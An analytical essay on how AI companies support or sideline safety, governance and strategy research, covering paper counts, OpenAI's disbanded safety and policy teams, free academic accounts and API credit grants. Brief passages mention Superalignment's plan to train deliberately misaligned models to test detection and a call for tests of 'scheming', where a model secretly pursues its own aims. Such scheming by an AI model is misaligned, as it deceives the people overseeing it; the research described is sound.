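Another commenter on Stein-Perlman's post questioned the analysis of companies' incentives to study model organisms. If researchers try to build model organisms and find it difficult, that is evidence that alignment is easier than people feared, which weakens the case for regulation. A company that expected this result would have a reason to do the research. The commenter also asked why control wasn't on the list of areas that need outside help, since the companies had published nothing on it and had little incentive to. In the study, Delaney and colleagues expect companies to take up control if outsiders first show that it is promising. But this leaves the hardest part of the work to outsiders, so control arguably belonged on the list.

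### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Newer counts cover more papers but do little to fill the gap. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compares research on safety, ethics and race in 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 1,708 (2.5%) come from conferences on ethics and society. Most of the rest come from machine-learning conferences, where a lawyer or economist who studies AI companies would be unlikely to publish. Safety papers rose to about 8% of accepted papers at the main machine-learning conferences in 2026, but only a few dozen since 2019 have been about policy or strategy, partly because of what these conferences are for. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, which organises some 800 links, deliberately leaves out policy and strategy.

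Companies also count their own papers. In its *AI Responsibility Update* (2025), Google claims more than 300 research papers on AI responsibility and safety. Strauss and colleagues found 383 papers across five companies, and Delaney and colleagues found 80 across three. These counts cover different periods and use different definitions, and almost any company can look committed to safety if the definition is broad enough.

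### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

In early April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a public paper in 2017.

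ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says that some papers were never published and that researchers aren't allowed to reveal secrets about Gemini, Google's main family of models. According to *Shifting Tides Google DeepMind Reportedly Slows Research Publications to Sharpen Competitive Edge*, DeepMind replied that its publication rules let researchers find out early what they can publish, which avoids wasted effort, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. These accounts come from the same newspaper story, so they don't confirm one another.

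Publication data offer some separate support. Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, and by more than any other institution's except possibly Meta's, whose website they hadn't searched. But output also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The universities have no commercial model like Gemini to protect, so something else must explain part of the decline, possibly a delay in adding recent papers to the database.

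An embargo on strategic papers probably holds back more capability research than safety research, which would make safety a larger share of a company's publications than of its research. Suppose a company has 90 people working on capability and 10 on safety, and each writes one paper a year. If it publishes all the safety papers but only a third of the capability papers, it releases 30 capability papers and 10 safety papers. Safety then makes up 25% of its publications but 10% of its research staff. For the same reason, the 16% that Strauss and colleagues found for companies is not an estimate of how much effort those companies put into safety.

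Companies hold back safety research too. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on how a model resists attacks may help attackers, so companies may do more robustness research than they publish. If the company in the example also withheld half of its safety papers, safety would make up 14% of its publications.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that industry now produces over 90% of notable AI models and that developers disclose the least about the most capable ones. They increasingly withhold training code, training data size and parameter counts. Stanford HAI also finds that transparency about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on, declined in 2025 after improving the year before. Governance researchers who need these facts can't get them from the companies' alignment papers, so some of these disclosures would matter more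 to them than another paper.

### Work that a count of papers misses

Counting papers gives the same weight to one that took two people a month as to one that took a large team and thousands of GPU-hours. Splitting credit between institutions, as Strauss and colleagues do, still doesn't measure the labor and compute behind each paper. Stein-Perlman calls counting papers "crude" because it ignores their quality and can miss valuable work in other forms. One commenter on his post thought that research outside the companies had probably done more for safety overall, an informed guess that no count of papers could confirm or refute.

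A count of zero papers can also be misleading. The IAPS study found no company papers on multi-agent safety, yet DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems and had published Melting Pot, a set of tests that measures how well AI systems cooperate. Delaney and colleagues say their method missed this work, for instance because a paper's first author worked elsewhere or its title lacked the right keywords.

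Policy work is especially easy to miss because much of it appears as blog posts, company policies and submissions to governments. The IAPS study left out research that companies had released in forms other than papers. Strauss and colleagues included research posts from Anthropic and OpenAI but not system cards, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Amodei's essays on slowing AI development have probably influenced the debate over rules more than most conference papers.

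Adding every post to the count would overstate how much research developers publish, because some posts report months of research while others only set out what the company would like governments to do. The count would still miss internal memos, which may contain much of a company's strategy research. A better way to tell whether developers want this work is to check whether they keep employing people to do it.

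## OpenAI's in-house teams for long-term and policy research

OpenAI is the easiest developer to check because many of its former employees have publicly described what happened to their teams. Since 2023, it has had four units working on long-term or policy questions, and only the economists still have their own team.

| Unit | Period | Subject | Reported staff | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Controlling AI much smarter than people | About 25 at the end | Staff moved to other teams |
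| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Whether OpenAI and the world are ready for AGI | Unknown | Staff moved to other teams |
| Economic research | Part of AGI Readiness until October 2024, separate since | Jobs, business use, growth | About 12 in August 2026 | Still hiring |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Promoting OpenAI's stated mission | 7 at the end | Staff moved to other teams |

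OpenAI's stated mission is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is a single AI system about as capable as a person in every area.

### Superalignment and the 20% promise

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a new team and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Methods such as RLHF depend on people judging a model's answers, which OpenAI expected they could not do reliably for a system much smarter than themselves.

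The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then use a lot of compute to have it do most of the work. Before relying on the system, the team would have to know it was safe. The team planned to use AI to help people check other AI, search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs in a model's internals, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its checks caught them.

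OpenAI assigned the Superalignment team only the technical problem of alignment, though it said the world would also need new institutions for governance. Customers will pay for alignment work on the models they use, but the team was meant to align models that did not exist yet.

OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The pledge dates from July 2023, so it excluded any compute OpenAI bought later. OpenAI gave no schedule for providing the compute over the four years, which run until July 2027. It promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and although the new team was its main bet, it expected many other teams to contribute. Leike still thought the pledge generous. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes him as saying that 20% "is not a small amount".

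For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team's work. One said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. In the last case, 14% to 17% would have been due after July 2026, more than two years after the team closed.

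As OpenAI grows, the promised compute becomes an even smaller share of its total. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year, doubled its total every year, and gave the work five units a year, it would keep its promise even though the work's share would fall from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth.

All six of Kahn's sources said that the Superalignment team never got close to 20%. OpenAI set its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra GPUs in between, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reports that the team got about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

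The team lasted a little over ten months. At a steady pace, about 4.3% of the July 2023 compute would have gone to the work by then, and 1% to 2% is less than half of that. The gap is smaller if the New Yorker's figure is a share of a total that had grown since July 2023, or if other teams were also using compute on the problem.

The team was almost certainly short of compute. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the deadline has not passed and OpenAI didn't specify which work counts when it made the promise. It later told US senators that it had committed the 20% to "AI safety", which covers much more than superintelligence and so makes the commitment easier to meet. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing what it has counted so far.

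In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. It also started Superalignment Fast Grants for outside researchers. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Internal politics may have made the shortage worse. In November 2023, Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its compute. Five of Kahn's sources said the problems grew worse after this. Another said the problems had existed from the start, which would mean the boardroom fight was not the main cause.

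Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI then closed the team and, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024), merged its work into wider research. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that safety work should focus on testing the models OpenAI was building rather than on theoretical methods for future ones. Many researchers would agree, although that approach also helps a company ship products.

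OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. His sources spoke anonymously, and some feared losing their shares in the company. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back the equity of former employees who criticised it. Altman said that he hadn't known about the clause, that OpenAI had never used it, and that he would have it changed. The clause is a reason to take the six accounts more seriously, since people were risking money to give them.

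### AGI Readiness

AGI Readiness did work closer to governance and strategy research. Its leader, Miles Brundage, had previously run OpenAI's policy research, and advised the executives and the board on whether the company was ready for more capable AI. Brundage writes in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that his teams started OpenAI's programme in which outsiders attack its models to find flaws, and led the work on its first few system cards. They also published on regulation, AI agents and controlling AI through computer chips.

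According to Piedmont Exedra, former member Rosie Campbell later testified that the team was particularly worried about a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI capability. A leading AI company could easily find that topic uncomfortable. There is no record of OpenAI promising the team staff or compute.

Brundage left in October 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that the team was breaking up. He wrote that no frontier developer, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI should do. He also wanted more independence and found OpenAI's limits on what he could publish too tight. But he considered some limits reasonable, had helped write several versions of the rules, and still recommended OpenAI as a place to work.

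Brundage explained in his post why he left, but not why OpenAI broke up the team instead of appointing a new leader. Most of the staff went to other teams, and he helped move some projects to Mission Alignment.

The team closed during a wider loss of staff. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) had reported in August that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. Campbell, who had worked on subjects such as AI sentience and rules for AI agents, told colleagues when she left that she no longer saw a place at OpenAI for that kind of policy research.

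In May 2026, Campbell testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, after Musk's lawyers called her as a witness. NeuronFeed quotes her as saying that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined and became more focused on products over time. The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict is therefore little evidence of whether Campbell was right.

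### Economic research

The economists had been a sub-team of AGI Readiness. In October 2024, they moved under Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, a Duke University professor who had just become OpenAI's first chief economist. By August 2026 his team had about a dozen people and he wanted to add more, according to Mint's *OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, highlights the skill set needed*.

According to ECO's *IA faz tarefas de escritório melhor que humanos em 80% dos casos* (2026), Chatterji divides the work into three parts: jobs and growth, how businesses adopt AI, and the economy after AGI, including what happens if AI systems begin to improve themselves. The third part is strategy research, and Chatterji admits that the usual tools of economics don't handle it well.

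The team's best-known product is GDPval, a test built from office tasks in 44 occupations. An AI model and a person each do a task, such as drafting a legal brief or building a cash-flow model, and a human or automated grader compares the results. Chatterji says the newest models do as well as people or better in about 80% of cases. He points out that these are selected tasks, not whole jobs, so the figure doesn't mean that AI could replace 80% of workers. He also said in *India is poised to lead global AI adoption* (The Indian Express, 2026) that OpenAI would release Signals, a database of how people use AI.

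The dispute about this team is over what it may publish. Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to release research on AI's negative economic effects, and that this had contributed to at least two departures, according to an extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Tom Cunningham, one of those who departed, left in September 2025. In his farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports.

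OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote in a memo that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish on hard subjects, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. All three accounts are based on the same WIRED article. They don't contradict OpenAI's reply, because a team can cover more subjects while becoming more careful about bad news.

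GDPval doesn't settle the question either. A finding that AI matches people on most office tasks may frighten office workers, but it is also good advertising for OpenAI. A harder test would be whether OpenAI would publish a study showing that its products had put a particular group of people out of work.

In August 2026, OpenAI also launched *Intelligence Age*, a series of essays on the future economy. In *The future of the firm*, Asirvatham and Mokski ask whether AI will make companies more bureaucratic and make pay more unequal. They describe the series as a home for "independent voices" and say that their views are not OpenAI's. Both work at OpenAI, so readers are unlikely to see them as fully independent.

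### Mission Alignment

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam, on 25 September 2024. Its main job was to promote the company's mission rather than to do technical alignment research. Such work may be mostly internal advice, so it is hard to judge from outside. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere. According to Data Phoenix, an OpenAI spokesperson called the change a routine reorganisation and said the staff would do similar work in their new roles.

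Achiam became "chief futurist". *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* quotes a blog post in which he described the new job as "studying how the world will change in response to AI, AGI, and beyond", which is close to a definition of strategy research. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that he had left the company by August. The projects that AGI Readiness had passed to Mission Alignment had lost their second team within a year and a half.

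### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In March 2026, within weeks of OpenAI closing Mission Alignment, Anthropic combined three research teams into the Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark. One team tests the most dangerous things Anthropic's models can do, another studies how people use them, and the third studies their economic effects. The economists' main output is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports based on how people use Claude.

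In 2021, Google DeepMind hired Allan Dafoe, founder of the Centre for the Governance of AI, to lead work on long-term strategy and governance. He and his colleagues have published on international institutions for advanced AI and on testing models for extreme risks. In 2024, another group of DeepMind researchers and outside academics wrote a book-length study of the ethics of AI assistants, which covers manipulation, economic effects and who gets access.

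These examples show that a frontier developer can retain long-term and policy researchers for years. They don't show how much freedom those researchers have, and DeepMind has tightened its publication rules for "strategic" papers on generative AI. The Anthropic Institute is too new to prove much, since OpenAI's Superalignment team also looked secure in its first few months and was later disbanded.

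### Why the teams closed

Commercial pressure is a good explanation for Superalignment's shortage of compute, because OpenAI could not use any GPU the team was using to train or run a product. The pressure has not eased since. Before OpenAI's planned stock market listing, Altman told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI also shut Sora, its video app, so safety and policy staff were not the only ones affected.

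OpenAI kept its economists partly because their work is useful to the company. OpenAI sells to businesses, so it benefits from knowing how they adopt AI. Governments also often ask about jobs, and economists can answer their questions.

Cost alone doesn't explain the end of Mission Alignment. Assuming, as a guess, that each of its seven employees cost $2 million a year, the team cost $14 million, or about 0.1% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion. OpenAI also kept paying them after the team ended. If commercial pressure led OpenAI to close the team, it probably did so by changing what managers considered important. Anthropic faces similar pressure and did the opposite, so a company's leaders clearly have some choice.

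OpenAI's explanation, ordinary reorganisation, is more plausible than its critics tend to allow, because the company reorganises often. TNW cites a Business Insider count of twelve executives who left in 2026. Superalignment and AGI Readiness both broke up around the time their leaders resigned. In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a new head of research and safety. Chief research officer Mark Chen said the aim was to give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

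The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denies this, but both agree that senior staff in different teams now handle biological and cyber risks. The case for this arrangement, as TNW sets it out, is that risk analysts who work alongside engineers can influence what the engineers build, whereas a central team's warnings may be ignored.

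This argument works well for model testing, because biological risk and cyber risk each have an obvious team to join, but much less well for strategy research. No product team is responsible for studying whether AI companies are becoming too powerful, and a researcher who joins a product team will probably work on something else. If these changes had only been reorganisations, we would expect the work to continue elsewhere in the company. Economic research did continue, under a more senior leader, but there is little public sign that the broader work of AGI Readiness did.

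Conflict of interest explains the disputes over publication better than it explains the closures. Brundage and Cunningham, in separate sources, both complained about limits on what they could publish. But Brundage's team had published on regulating companies like OpenAI, so the company tolerated at least some of this work. There is no direct evidence that it closed any of these teams to suppress a finding.

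The record suggests that OpenAI never gave long-term research high enough priority to protect it when a leader left or a product needed GPUs. This is less sinister than suppressing the research, but it makes little difference to whether the research gets done.

### Whether governance research belongs in companies

Brundage's case for leaving is partly that it is hard to be impartial about a company when you see the people who run it every day. He thinks he was probably somewhat biased himself. He also says readers are right to be suspicious of policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He found this suspicion especially frustrating when he wanted to warn that AI was improving quickly, because people often dismiss such warnings as hype when they come from an AI company.

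Honest researchers can't fully solve this problem, because the company decides what to release. Suppose a team finishes ten sound studies, five favourable to the company and five unfavourable. If the company publishes all the favourable studies and two of the unfavourable ones, 71% of the published studies are favourable, even though every result is correct. An outside researcher may also have biases, including those of a funder, but the company can't withhold the paper.

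Insiders can also find it hard to criticise their employer and stay. Leike made his complaints public after he resigned. David Robinson of OpenAI's Safety Systems team quit in September 2026 and then wrote in The Atlantic that the company's optimism had made things dangerous, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Soon afterwards, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking up. OpenAI denied firing them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

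The main argument for staying is that insiders see what outsiders can't, including models before release, internal test results and the reasons behind decisions. Brundage accepted that he would lose some of this access, but thought public information was enough to show that governments should act quickly. In October 2024, he saw no large gap between the models inside the companies and those the public could use. His argument is weaker now that only a few selected organisations can use some of the strongest models.

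Insiders can also change what a company does. An outsider could have written a paper recommending system cards, but Brundage's team got OpenAI to publish them. He still thinks companies need some insiders who push for good policy positions, and that safety and security research belongs inside a company more often than policy research does.

That seems about right. People who want to improve a company's own procedures usually need to work there. Research on which laws should bind the company, or whether it has too much power, is more credible from someone it doesn't employ. Insiders know more, which is a reason to want their help with that research, but it is at least as good a reason to share more of what they know with outsiders.

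## Free accounts, credits and grants from developers

Developers mostly give outsiders free use of products they already sell. A free account reveals nothing about how the company works, uses only some of its computing, and may lead to a paying customer. If the incentive argument is right, we should expect developers to give the most to scientists, whose discoveries make good advertising, less to safety researchers, and very little to people who study AI companies and the rules for them.

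### OpenAI's accounts for academics

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Academic Researchers on 29 July 2026. It promised free accounts to 10,000 people that summer and to 100,000 through 2027 in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Each successful applicant could use OpenAI's frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and invite up to four collaborators from the same institution. Collaborators counted towards the total, so 100,000 accounts could mean as few as 20,000 research teams.

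Each free account was roughly equal to a year of ChatGPT Pro, which costs $200 a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). At list price, that is worth $2,400 a person, or $12,000 for a team of five. All 100,000 accounts would be worth $240 million, though they would cost OpenAI less to provide. OpenAI describes the programme as part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside science, which also covers a $50 million university initiative and work with US national laboratories.

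By 10 August, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 places. It put new applicants on a waiting list and held a lottery among eligible teams for the first 10,000 places. If all 13,000 teams had been eligible and wanted five places each, about 15% of them would have won.

On 16 November, OpenAI doubled its target to 200,000 researchers (*Broadening access to AI for scientists*). By then, 20,000 people in 33 countries had joined, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026). The next round offers 50,000 grants, enough for 150,000 people, on less generous terms.

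| | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 100,000 researchers | 200,000 researchers |
| Account | Equivalent to ChatGPT Pro | ChatGPT Plus |
| People per team | 5 | 3 |
| Collaborators | From the same institution | From any academic institution |
| Selection | Lottery among eligible applicants | First come, first served |
| Length | 12 months | Up to 12 months |

If Plus still costs $20 a month, as it did for years, a team's grant is now worth $720 at list price instead of $12,000. If the first 20,000 people all have Pro accounts and the other 180,000 get Plus, the whole programme would be worth about $91 million at list price. The original plan would have been worth $240 million, though OpenAI hoped to reach only half as many people.

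OpenAI says it made the switch because most participants' use would have fitted within the Plus limits, so the same resources can reach more teams. This makes sense for occasional users, but the heaviest users lose out, and they appear to attempt the hardest work. In OpenAI's figures from July, nearly 7% of requests from the top fifth of users in each field were for tasks that would take a person four hours or more, compared with 3.5% among everyone else.

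After feedback from researchers, OpenAI replaced the lottery with a first-come, first-served rule, which favours people who hear about the offer early and have time to apply at once. Eligible researchers on the waiting list get their instructions before applications open to everyone else.

### Which researchers qualify

OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* currently lists seven eligible fields: biological sciences, chemistry and materials, computer science, earth and planetary sciences, engineering, mathematics, and physics. The list omits law, economics, political science, history and philosophy. Applicants must be faculty members or postdoctoral researchers at an eligible academic institution and have published work related to their field in the past three years. The affiliation requirement excludes anyone who works at a think tank or independent non-profit, as many AI governance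 and strategy researchers do.

The required proof of publication also limits who can apply. The University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), a notice to staff, told applicants in August to provide a paper from arXiv, bioRxiv or ChemRxiv, three websites where scientists post drafts. NDTV's *OpenAI Offers Free ChatGPT Plus To Indian Researchers For 1 Year* (2026) describes a similar requirement for the November round. Legal scholars and economists more often post their drafts elsewhere.

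A few governance researchers could still get in through workarounds. arXiv's computer science section includes a category for computers and society, so someone in a computer science department who writes about AI regulation might satisfy every rule. Under the November terms, collaborators can also come from other universities, and the published rules require only that they be "eligible" and have an academic email address. A law professor who knew the right computer scientist could perhaps join their team.

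People who study AI systems can qualify as computer scientists, but the programme is of limited use to them. Axios points out that it doesn't meet their main request, which is for model weights and training data. It doesn't include API credits either, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI announces free ChatGPT access for academic researchers*. The July package included Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A strategy researcher with an account could have Codex write the simulation described earlier, but would have to pay for the simulation's calls to a model.

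For reading, drafting and criticising arguments, an account is probably more useful than a small amount of API credit. It needs no programming, and the help page doesn't require users to show OpenAI a paper before publishing it. Governance researchers do a lot of this kind of work, so the eligibility rules are a real loss to them.

### OpenAI's reasons, and the worry about dependence

OpenAI says that the benefits of frontier AI should not be concentrated in a few companies and well-funded laboratories. It also says, "Our strategy is not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention", because researchers know their own questions best. The principle is good, but OpenAI applies it only within the seven fields. The same reasoning holds for researchers outside those fields, such as an economist who wants to study how AI changes the balance of power between companies and governments.

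Less suspicious reasons could also explain the list of fields. There are many scientists and engineers, AI has recently become very useful to mathematicians, and a cure for a disease is easier to value than a paper on institutions. OpenAI can also check an answer in mathematics more easily than one in political philosophy, which makes researchers' feedback more useful for improving its models. The company says it wants this feedback.

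Critics think OpenAI's main purpose in giving scientists free AI is to make them dependent on the company. In The Next Web's *OpenAI is giving 100,000 scientists free AI*, unnamed sceptics describe a cycle in which OpenAI gives researchers limited computing, learns from what they do, and keeps the most powerful computing for itself. Scientists who get used to ChatGPT are then hard for a competitor to win over. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Free AI for 100,000 Scientists Is a Quiet Land Grab* makes the same case in very similar words, also without naming its analysts, so it adds little support. Engadget's *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers* suggests a simpler motive, since fields that rely on OpenAI's tools may later pay for them.

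OpenAI has a university market to protect. Avvenire's *Cinque aspetti problematici del rapporto tra l'Università e le Big Tech* (2026), an Italian opinion piece, describes an agreement that lets Italian universities buy ChatGPT licences at a discount until October 2028, under a tender with a base value of €30 million. The University of Milan charges its members €7.05 a month before tax for a licence. When free accounts expire, a university will find it harder to refuse a contract if its best-known scientists have been using them.

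Avvenire's deeper objection is that academics who search their own university's archives with a chatbot let an outside company's model do the first reading and interpretation, based on assumptions the academics may not understand. It wants universities to keep control of how people search this material. Rincon (2026), in *An open letter to academic colleagues consuming genAI*, objects more generally to academics relying on such tools. He reads OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematical manuscripts as marketing designed to make scientists afraid of falling behind. He also reports that younger colleagues feel sick about how quickly AI is taking over their departments.

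Users' dependence on OpenAI will vary with how they use the account. Someone who asks ChatGPT to explain a proof can put the same question to a competitor's model in a minute, but a team that has connected its databases, shared files and code to an OpenAI workspace would have much more to move. OpenAI probably has a commercial motive for offering the accounts, but its effect will be unknown until 2027, when the first free accounts expire and it becomes possible to see how many teams pay to stay.

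Researchers who study OpenAI itself may worry that a harsh paper will count against them, because the company decides who gets an account and whether to offer another. This concern is speculative, and a first-come rule gives OpenAI less discretion than choosing projects on merit would. It is still a reason to seek funding elsewhere as well.

OpenAI may study how participants use ChatGPT and publish the results in aggregate, but it doesn't train models on their data by default. According to NDTV, OpenAI's economists have analysed more than 580,000 scientific messages from 1,819 participants and surveyed 251. Respondents estimated that the same work would have taken 1.9 times as long without AI.

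Participants reported an uplift of 1.9, where uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work. This is weak evidence of the true figure because the study had no comparison group working without AI, and people who apply for a free AI account probably already think well of AI. Participants also had to guess how long their work would have taken without it.

### What $1,000 of API credit buys

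Developers have separate programmes for safety researchers, which usually offer API credit. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared what seven companies offered. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gave safety and alignment researchers $1,000 of credit, and sometimes more. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, which had reopened that February, gave them up to $1,000. Both companies applied their standard usage policies, so the credits did not exempt researchers from the rules for ordinary customers.

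API prices differ between models and change often. At example prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, $1,000 pays for 100 million input tokens ($400) and 30 million output tokens ($600). The table shows what different kinds of studies would cost at these prices, with input assumed to be 90% of the tokens in the last three rows.

| Study | Tokens in | Tokens out | Cost |
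|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 short questions, each with 1,000 tokens in and 300 out | 100 million | 30 million | $1,000 |
| Reports of 6,000 tokens on each of 5,000 policy documents of 20,000 tokens | 100 million | 30 million | $1,000 |
| 71 attempts at cyber tasks with AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens | 160 million | 18 million | $994 |
| The strategy simulation: 300 runs and 40 literature reviews | 261 million | 29 million | $1,624 |
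| The same simulation with a cheaper model for the actors | 261 million | 29 million | $549 |

A hundred thousand questions is plenty for a study of how a model behaves. A researcher could ask 100 questions 1,000 times each and measure how often the model gives a certain answer to each one, to within about three percentage points. The doctoral student in Bucknall and Trager's interviews couldn't easily afford this type of experiment without credits.

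A $1,000 credit runs out quickly in tests of long tasks. At $14 per attempt, it covers 71 attempts, or about ten at each of seven tasks, as few as in AISI's network takeover test. If half of the tokens were output, each attempt would cost $30, and the credit would cover only 33. Developers usually charge for the tokens a model produces while it reasons, even if the user never sees them, so a reasoning model can easily cost more than a researcher expects.

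For the strategy simulation project, $1,000 would cover the literature reviews and about 176 of the 300 runs if the researcher used the best model throughout. But eight of every nine calls simulate an actor, and the other goes to the game master, whose judgement affects the whole run. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's lighter Luna model costs 80% less than Sol, its strongest model at the time. If the researcher used a model with that discount for the actors and kept the best one for the game master and the reviews, the whole project would cost about $550.

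A standard credit grant is large enough for at least a first version of a serious strategy project. A real project would need more, because researchers make mistakes, change their design and try other scenarios. Still, a few thousand dollars would cover a lot of work, and eligibility is a bigger obstacle than cost. The Future of Life Institute says both programmes are for safety and alignment researchers. A governance researcher testing whether models follow their developers' published rules could reasonably apply, since that is a study of model behaviour. Someone using a model to study past arms races would have a much weaker case.

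API credits also give researchers only the access that customers have. The 2024 forum post *AI labs can boost external safety research* noted that Anthropic was giving some researchers API credits but had given only one of them fine-tuning or deeper access.

### Early access and larger grants

OpenAI has occasionally offered safety researchers access that customers couldn't buy. In December 2024, it invited them to apply to use its next frontier models before release (*Early access for safety testing*). It suggested that applicants build tests for dangerous capabilities or demonstrate, under controlled conditions, serious harm that widely used models could not yet cause. Applications closed on 10 January 2025.

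Both suggestions were for technical work, and one of OpenAI's examples was a set of tests for "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. OpenAI did call the program flexible, though, and a paper on how governments should respond to a dangerous capability might have used its results. The program was separate from the formal testing that OpenAI arranges with outside evaluators.

In August 2026, Thinking Machines, which had recently released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, offered up to $50,000 per grant in credits for Tinker, its fine-tuning service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*). The maximum is 50 times the usual API grant, and the credits pay for a deeper form of access.

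In one experiment the company suggests, researchers would fine-tune a model on skills that defenders need, such as finding and patching software flaws, then measure how much defenders and attackers each gain. If defenders gain much more, developers could improve models in ways that make everyone safer. The researchers would have to check that the training hadn't merely hidden the model's attacking skills, because an attacker might restore them with a little more training.

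Some of the topics come close to governance research. Thinking Machines wants estimates of "marginal risk", meaning the harm an open-weight model makes possible beyond what people could already do. Legislators would need those estimates to decide whether to restrict such models. The company also wants to know whether small experiments can predict how risks will grow as training scales up. The list is deliberately incomplete, so researchers could propose other topics.

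Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants* lists four criteria for proposals: how directly they address important problems in model safety, whether the team can carry them out, whether their measurements capture what they are supposed to, and how easily others could reproduce the method. Applicants had to send at least a one-page summary, the CVs of all expected participants, and contact details. The company planned to review proposals within a week of the 25 September deadline. Grantees get up to six months of support with regular check-ins. A study of marginal risk would fit the criteria well, but a study of who should control an AI company would fail the first one and would benefit little from fine-tuning credits.

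Two other programmes offered about $10 million each. One was OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, launched in 2023, which funded technical research on aligning AI systems smarter than people, including interpretability and how people can supervise such systems. It did not cover governance or strategy. OpenAI disbanded the team behind it in 2024.

The AI Safety Fund is more independent. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and several philanthropic funders also contributed. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the Meridian Institute administered the fund separately from the companies. In 2024, the fund gave its first grants to researchers it had invited to apply, for work on testing models' capabilities and risks. It planned to hold open calls after that.

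The fund promised to publish research results on its website, which reduces the risk that a company will suppress an unwelcome finding. But it would pay only for research on models already in use, so it could not support early warnings about unreleased ones. Although an independent administrator was in charge, the fund's open calls would favour "technical research" on finding, assessing and reducing risks, and governance research was not a priority.

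### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison covers money, mentoring and deep access to models. MATS, which appears in the table, is an independent programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors.

| Company | Deeper access to models | Mentoring and funding |
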